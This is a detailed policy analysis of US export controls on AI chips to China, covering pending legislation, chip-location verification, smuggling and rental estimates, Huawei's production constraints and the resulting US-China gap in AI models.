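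The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one.

The licence requirement applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad, so it does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent remote access to chips inside the United States. According to Baker McKenzie, the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government extend export controls to remote access that poses a serious risk to national security.

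BIS (2026) said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over Nvidia chips reaching China, which may explain the wording.

### The bills before Congress

Executive rules can change quickly, as they did for the H20, and can become part of a negotiation. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes how Senate Democrats publicly pressed President Trump over export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026. Members of both parties now want to write the main restrictions into law by attaching three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

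- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips such as the B300 to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also has provisions on remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving their governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

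The first of these measures entered the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Within days, Beijing objected that the three measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last the sponsors needed, with the full text of the defence package expected within days. Both houses must still pass the bill and the president must sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from the same annual bill.

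The MATCH Act depends most on cooperation from other countries. Negotiators have already softened it so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them at all. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected revenue this year. If the Netherlands refuses, the United States can still impose its rules because ASML's machines contain American parts, but doing so would put some strain on the alliance it relies on.

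### Finding diverted chips

Smuggling can undermine even the strictest rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten schemes, but the total could be higher because nobody knows what share of smuggling investigators have detected.

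In Tavenner's interview, Jacob Feldgoise discusses a study he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They compared five ways to check where exported chips are: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each method was accurate, repeatable and secure against tampering, and whether its results could be verified. Only in-person inspections and one form of geolocation met all four criteria.

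The geolocation method times a signal to work out how far away a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message and measures the delay before it receives a code that only that chip can produce. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

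CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling patterns. In every one, location checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as visits did. But the researchers say location checks have serious limitations and recommend visits as a follow-up. A chip that doesn't respond might be in China, or it might be broken or disconnected. Location checks also can't detect whether a chip that is where it should be is working for a Chinese customer.

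The Chip Security Act would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, although CSET rated inventory tools as too insecure. On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Unless the software also verifies location in a way operators cannot fake, it will mostly catch careless ones. Still, either inventory monitoring or location tracking would supply some of the surveillance that Farrell and Newman's theory assumes and the chip trade has lacked.

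The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips, shows how slowly enforcement works without such tools. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) gives the official timeline. American investigators noticed suspicious activity in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Officials later inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, who left that August. The Justice Department then took over with a criminal investigation. Singapore had opened its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

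The Commerce Department paused its inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The suspected diversion of chips to China is unproven, but if it happened in 2024, the chips have had two years of use there, a large part of an AI chip's life.

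Enforcement has since become a public issue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal that also involved Megaspeed's former chief executive. He returned on 23 November after President Trump told the board that Huang was not a security risk. According to Nash, the Commerce Department has restricted seven other Asian firms. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

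### How much would exports change the ratio?

Supporters of controls argue mostly from scenarios. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, estimates how much of the AI compute produced in 2026 each country would get. It assumes that American firms produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips, that the United States gets 75% of the chips not sent to China, and that China makes the equivalent of 167,000 B300s itself. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States would get the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, 31 times as much as China.

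| Scenario for 2026 | US (million B300e) | China (million B300e) | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 5.17 | 0.17 | 31 to 1 |
| Smuggling equal to 4% of planned American output | 5.17 | 0.44 | 11.7 to 1 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 5.17 | About 1.3 | 4 to 1 |
| All American chip firms sell freely, with high Chinese demand | | | 1 to 1.1 |

Every row of the table except the last assumes that manufacturers can replace the chips that go to China. If they cannot, the American lead is slightly smaller.

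In this model, China starts with so little compute that even a small inflow of chips sharply reduces the US lead. Smuggling 4% of American output cuts the lead by more than half, and legal sales at their former scale then cut what remains by about two-thirds. On these numbers, catching smugglers matters nearly as much as refusing export licences.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applies the same analysis to the H200. It estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China, depending on whether developers can use the Blackwell chips' faster 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Chinese developers could also build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money, and their government could subsidise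 the difference.

McGuire considers sending China three million H200s in 2026. They would provide only about 9% of the compute that Nvidia produces, but China could not make that much compute in a year until at least 2028. Adding three million H100-equivalents to Pilz and Khan's projection for the end of 2026 would nearly double the compute in China. The ratio of compute located in the United States to compute located in China would fall from 11:1 to just under 6:1.

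These scenarios assume that China wants the chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, though McGuire said this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. A year after the H200 decision, sales had not reached the scale of his scenario.

The scenarios also allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. China's 26% share in the third row of the table is IFP's estimate of its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, so the earlier pattern of trade would produce a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. Estimates of actual compute by location are between 7 and 11 to 1. If that comparison is fair, the controls have roughly doubled or tripled the American lead despite smuggling. This estimate could easily be too high, because it compares one year's production with a stock built up over several years, and because Chinese companies might have spent less than American ones even without the controls.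 Black market prices are independent evidence that the controls hurt Chinese buyers. Downing reports that they had surged to $2.8 million for a rack of B300s, which buyers with enough legal supply would not pay.

### Substitution, revenue and buyers

Critics mainly worry that export controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and would have kept buying them. Without access to those chips, the companies have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei revenue and thousands of engineers who find and fix faults in its software. Japan's restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

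Supporters of the controls answer that China was already set on self-sufficiency. It founded its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and can guarantee Huawei customers by telling state bodies what to buy. They add that Huawei's sales are limited by a shortage of factories rather than of orders. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, far more than most estimates, it would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, American sales add to China's supply without taking customers from Huawei.

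This answer holds as long as the controls on tools and memory do. Chip restrictions raise demand for Chinese chips, which Chinese factories can't meet because of the restrictions on chipmaking machines. If China got enough machines, or learned to build them, the chip controls would guarantee its manufacturers a large home market. Supporters of the controls therefore have good reason to care more about the MATCH Act than about any single chip. Both IFP reports and McGuire's also come from advocates of controls and date from late 2025, and outsiders still have to guess at Huawei's output.

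The argument that export restrictions deprive American companies of revenue is weaker when chips are in short supply. China once provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, money that could have paid for research. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt warns more broadly, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), that the pending bills would harm the American chip industry. While memory is scarce, however, Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it makes to other customers, so losing a Chinese order costs it little. It would lose more if demand elsewhere fell. Makers of chipmaking tools are more exposed, because China builds many factories for ordinary chips and few other customers could replace its orders.

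Controls may also drive away buyers in other countries. A Brazilian or Thai company that now needs a licence has reason to look for another supplier, particularly after the rules for the H20 changed twice in four months. At present it has no good alternative, since China cannot supply its own companies, let alone export in quantity. The risk is greater for the 2030s than for the next few years, and it grows with each rule that restricts companies in friendly countries but exempts their American competitors.

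## Where does China get its AI compute?

Chinese companies get AI compute by buying chips from Chinese designers, importing foreign chips legally, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in data centres abroad. At the end of 2025, Chinese-designed chips supplied about a third of their compute, and many of those chips contained foreign parts.

### Adding up the four channels

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most detailed count of China's AI compute by channel.

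| Channel | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei's chips make up nearly four-fifths of the first row. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is a distant second, with about 70,000 H100e.

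The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low end matches the sum of the four low ends, and its high end matches the sum of the four high ends, as if all four estimates had to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4 million.

A second ChinaTalk article also reaches 2.8 million H100e, starting from the compute that Chinese AI models need. The article calculates a minimum of 558,000 H100e, then assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million, so the matching figure is weaker support than it seems.

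Other counts broadly support ChinaTalk's estimates. Epoch AI puts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies openly own at just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures for roughly the same chips come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8%. A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, put the country's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

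The total has grown quickly since. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports an October estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that China will have 4.6 million H100e by the end of 2026. IFP attributes about 24% of Chinese compute to rental abroad and 22% to smuggling. The other 54%, or 2.5 million H100e, would have to come from legal imports and Chinese-designed chips. ChinaTalk counted 1.36 million from those two sources at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026 and assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which implies that all Chinese designers together would add 1.1 million. That brings the sum to 2.46 million, close to the 2.5 million implied by IFP's estimate.

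Pilz and Khan's newer projection for the same date is 5.1 million H100e, a third of it rented abroad. The two projections nearly agree on the compute inside China (3.5 million in October's, 3.4 million in December's). They differ on rental, the hardest channel to measure.

### Why Huawei cannot make more

Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to manufacture them. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns with older equipment by exposing the same layer several times. This is slow and costly, and each extra exposure can introduce errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei. Huawei therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors.

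SMIC's reported yield, the fraction of its chips that work, was below 50% in 2025, compared with 90% at TSMC for a similar process (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Yield falls exponentially with the size of a die, a single piece of silicon, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, 35% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would work, and only 18% of those measuring 665.

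Those larger sizes roughly match the dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. By shrinking the die, Huawei would get 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer in this example. It had less need to save wafer space with the 910C, because many of that chip's dies came from TSMC. But the smaller die also does less computation. The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed, so it counts as 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.77 for the 910C.

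Memory limits production even more than silicon does. Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), originally about 13 million stacks, to run out in 2026, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT has only just begun to mass-produce HBM. Huawei has responded by splitting its Ascend 950 chip into two versions. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones. The 950PR is meant for the first stage of inference, when a chip reads the whole request and needs less bandwidth.

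| Huawei's expected 2026 output | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The chip counts are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column multiplies them by 0.5 or 0.77. Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Only one chip in six uses Chinese HBM.

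IFP's estimate is lower still, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei in 2026, as cited in Feith's *AI American Dream*. Epoch AI's figure converts to about 350,000. Much of the gap comes from Huawei's 950PR chip, without which Epoch AI's figure would fall to about 200,000.

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It starts with forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It then adjusts for yield, the time needed to turn wafers into finished chips, and demand for the same memory from rival Chinese chip designers.

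| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute (the product of the two) | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China's memory supply would improve enormously by 2028, but most of the benefit would be offset because the speed of Nvidia's chips is increasing much faster than that of Huawei's. Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s that year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only 11%.

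The apparent fall from 4% in 2026 to 1% in 2028 is partly due to a change in what Epoch AI counts. The 2026 figure includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with slower memory, which the 2028 figure excludes. If Huawei keeps making chips like the 950PR, its actual share in 2028 should be higher than 1%.

Huawei may also improve its chips faster than Epoch AI assumed. The company presented an accelerated roadmap in September (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). It plans clusters of 15,488 chips with a combined speed of 120,000 petaflops, or about 7.7 petaflops per chip (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). If that is a 4-bit rating, it is nearly twice what the earlier roadmap implied for the same generation. Huawei's output in 2028 might then be 2% of Nvidia's instead of 1%, if the chips arrive on time and need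 no more memory.

For the 2030s, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits to make up for SMIC's coarser patterns. The first phone chip to use it has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Stacking is much harder with big AI chips, because both layers must work and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. At a defect density that leaves about half of two-layer phone chips working, only about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028.

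In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. That would be more than ten times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its compute at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% of that at SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest site in the United States. Epoch AI estimated the campus's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and judged which buildings were running from signs such as spinning fans and parked cars. It then estimated the compute from Huawei's disclosures and the chips available at the time.

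Huawei's Horinger campus has grown from 19,000 H100 equivalents in one building in June 2025 to 81,000 in three buildings in August 2026. A fourth building should bring it to 104,000 at the end of 2026, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028. Even so, Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind xAI's Colossus 2 until at least 2028 (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

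Weaker chips also raise the cost of computing power at Horinger. The campus cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Its computing equipment needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI projects that the fifth building, which will use the Ascend 950, would need about 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. The switch from TSMC's silicon to SMIC's could therefore make Huawei's newest data centres less energy-efficient than its older ones.

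DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly plans to use 160,000 Ascend chips. If they belong to the 950 series, they would supply about 81,000 H100e, as much as the Horinger campus has today. That would be a large cluster for China, but a single American site, New Carlisle, has more than eight times as much.

### Can large systems make up for weak chips?

Some analysts think comparing individual chips makes China look weaker than it is. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao argues that Huawei's chips do not each need to match Nvidia's if Huawei can connect enough of them and keep them in use. His main evidence is systems like the CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025.

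Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, using 6,912 optical modules, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. Every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, as in Nvidia's 72-chip rack. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that the system delivers about 300 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the Nvidia rack. Each Ascend is a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but CloudMatrix has five times as many chips.

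Huawei's Ascend chips need more power, money and memory than Nvidia's to reach the same computing speed. By the chip ratings in Blablová and Rahman's table, the 384 Ascends draw 3.7 times as much power as 72 of Nvidia's B200s and are 1.8 times as fast. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the newer Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar, though the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

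China has enough electricity to run Huawei's AI chips. All the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2 gigawatts, a small load for China's grid, if each drew as much power as a 910C and cooling and other equipment doubled the total. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe the country's huge expansion of electricity supply as its main advantage over the United States in AI. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China will accept slower chips and higher power use in return for control over its chip supply.

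Power does not relieve the shortage of memory, however, and CloudMatrix contains 3.6 times as much HBM as the Nvidia rack, or twice as much per unit of computing speed. A large system can solve problems that are too big for a small one, but it does not increase the number of chips in the country. According to a reply in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online forum discussion, Huawei had parts for about 1.1 million 910Cs, enough to match one very large American site if a single buyer got them all. The commenter thought Huawei would more plausibly sell them piecemeal.

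Huawei planned to ship a larger system, with 8,192 chips, at the end of 2026. At that size, it can no longer connect every chip to every other at full speed, so data between distant chips must pass through shared links, which may be congested. Some AI models, such as mixture-of-experts models, suit this arrangement. They send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, so engineers can spread the sub-networks over many chips and try to keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei does not publish the measurements that would show how well its network handles this traffic.

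Software also holds China back. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a later claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now train large models. Good system design probably lets China get more from each Ascend than H100e figures imply, but only extraordinarily good design could offset a 25-fold difference in output.

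### Legal imports, and why Beijing limits them

Between 2020 and 2025, China legally bought foreign chips with the combined computing power of about 460,000 H100s. Nearly half of this compute came from some 1.5 million H20s. These are more useful for inference than their share of the compute would indicate, because together they have as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s.

H200 imports could have added far more compute. The American government reportedly capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). A customer with a full allocation would get almost as much compute as Horinger has. ChinaTalk left H200s out of its April count because the orders were unconfirmed, some chips are reportedly held in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China. Large deliveries in 2026 also seem unlikely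 because Chinese-designed chips and earlier imports already account for nearly all the compute that IFP does not attribute to smuggling or rental.

Beijing's own restrictions also limit China's supply of AI compute. The government discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed sales to resume, even though Chinese companies were short of compute. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and Shilov reports that it shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand exceeded supply. This weakens the usual explanation for Beijing's policy, which is that it wants to protect Huawei's market.

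The long-term case for refusing US chips is stronger. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, described an aggressive Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Companies that have to use Ascend chips help Huawei fix its software, and Huawei can design later chips around their needs. Chinese officials have also seen Washington allow, block and again allow sales of the same chip within a few months, so they have good reason not to let important services depend on US chips. McGuire may also be right that China refused the H20 to bargain for something better.

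Whatever the motive, China is giving up compute now for a more secure supply later. Rental and smuggling have made this easier by letting its AI companies keep using Nvidia chips while official policy favours Huawei.

### How much is smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Every smuggled chip must be diverted from the legal supply chain and sold to a buyer, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from diversions and once from sales, then combined the results.

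Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips have been smuggled into China in two ways, one based on supply and the other on the Chinese market. For the supply estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its median assumption, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find about a quarter of the smuggling. This gives 530,000 H100e. For the market estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers that do not use dealers. This gives 700,000 H100e.

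The detection rate is mostly a guess, and the allegations come from few sources. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged compute, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If most of the missing 50,000 turned up elsewhere in South-East Asia, the estimate would fall considerably. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its two methods, which produced a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent.

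ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carry more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The two estimates are closer in number of chips, at 466,000 and 378,000.

The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records amounts to roughly 90,000 H100e, about a seventh of Epoch AI's median estimate. This is evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it cannot confirm Epoch AI's total. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

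More recent evidence suggests a higher estimate of smuggled compute. IFP's figure of 22% of 4.6 million H100e would be about 1 million by the end of 2026. Nanos and colleagues traced 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips to China, which would be about 1.35 million H100e if they supplied as much compute per gigawatt as OpenAI's data centres. However, smuggled chips are less useful than legal ones because Nvidia will not repair them, and buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

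### Renting abroad

Estimates of how much AI compute Chinese companies rent once differed more than 13-fold. In May 2026, King put the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). For the lower bound, she added up the deals that journalists had reported. For the upper bound, she started with the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China, to companies that do not rent out chips, and to cloud companies that reserve them for American AI developers, which left about 9 million that anyone might rent.

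The upper bound would be right only if China rented every available chip. King thought the true figure was probably near the lower bound if the reports were accurate. Cloud companies do not publish the totals, so researchers have had to estimate how many deals journalists missed. ChinaTalk got its median of 1 million by simulating many combinations of known and undiscovered projects.

Pilz and Khan project 670,000 B300e for the end of 2026. This is two and a half times as much compute as King's lower bound, which is the same number in a smaller unit.

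Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion in compute leases with Chinese customers including Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a Financial Times report described in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent will get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia, equivalent to about 15,000 H100s. The largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle.

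Offshore data centres give ByteDance access to chips that it cannot legally import. A B300 does about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950, runs software that ByteDance's engineers already know, and comes with Nvidia's support. The company can also serve its many users outside China from nearby. The delay in sending data to and from China should not prevent Chinese companies from using offshore chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk thought it might. The constant exchange of results during training takes place between chips in the same data centre, and engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and copy back the finished model. A more serious obstacle, suggested by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, is that Chinese law restricts sending users' data abroad.

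*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Commerce Department was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in November Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad, fearing that the scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead to new limits. Downing reports that cards that comply with the export rules were also running short in China by then.

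The licence rule that followed threatens China's future compute more than its current compute. Before the rule, according to 정, IFP expected Chinese compute to grow from 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, with the rented part rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. Rentals would have supplied more than 40% of that growth. Domestic production could not easily replace them, since the expected increase of 1.8 million H100e in rentals is twice what Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

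Some of that expansion has already stopped. Nvidia told its partners to halt server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. DAMAC, an Emirati company that had supplied Nvidia compute to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. ByteDance may lose less than its competitors because recommending videos is a large part of its business, and the rule exempts recommendation systems for social media and online shopping if they meet certain conditions.

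## Does more compute produce better AI?

More compute produces better AI. American developers have about ten times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, but their best public models are only a few months ahead. The lead is short mainly because Chinese developers can use methods, and sometimes data, that American compute helped to produce.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. He counted from 1 September, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's parameters on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Moonshot had offered the model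 through its own apps since 24 October, when the lag between the two countries was about 53 days.

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For Moonshot, that level is 368, the score of Claude Fable 5.2. How long Moonshot will take to reach it is a forecast that depends on how much compute the company can get.

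### From a compute ratio to a time lag

A simple model gives the lag one would expect from compute alone. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, and both multiply their compute by g every year. The follower then has as much compute today as the leader had L years ago, where g to the power L equals R. Taking logarithms gives:

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in the same year. A growth factor of 3.3 a year falls between the two. At that rate, a ratio of 10 gives a lag of ln(10) / ln(3.3), or about 1.9 years. The table also covers ratios of 6 and 18, the ends of Pilz and Khan's 80% interval for the largest developers.

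| US-to-China ratio | Lag if compute grows 2.5 times a year | 3.3 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 to 1 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 18 to 1 | 3.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |

Even the shortest of these lags is five times the observed lag of 93 days. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows 1.36-fold in 93 days, so Chinese developers are doing about as well as the model predicts for a country facing a compute lead of 1.36 to 1. Other causes must account for the remaining factor of about seven.

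### Do benchmarks understate the gap?

Part of the discrepancy comes from the tests. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, or accidentally on the questions themselves, which raises its score more than its general ability. Easy tests also hide differences between models, because every good model scores close to 100%.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was eight months behind American models (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched American ones released two months earlier. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

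CAISI combined its benchmarks by giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assuming that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. It then chose the values that best fit the models' actual successes and failures. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI is an American agency and may have an interest in finding an American lead, but it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results.

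A separate comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, supports the same conclusion. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

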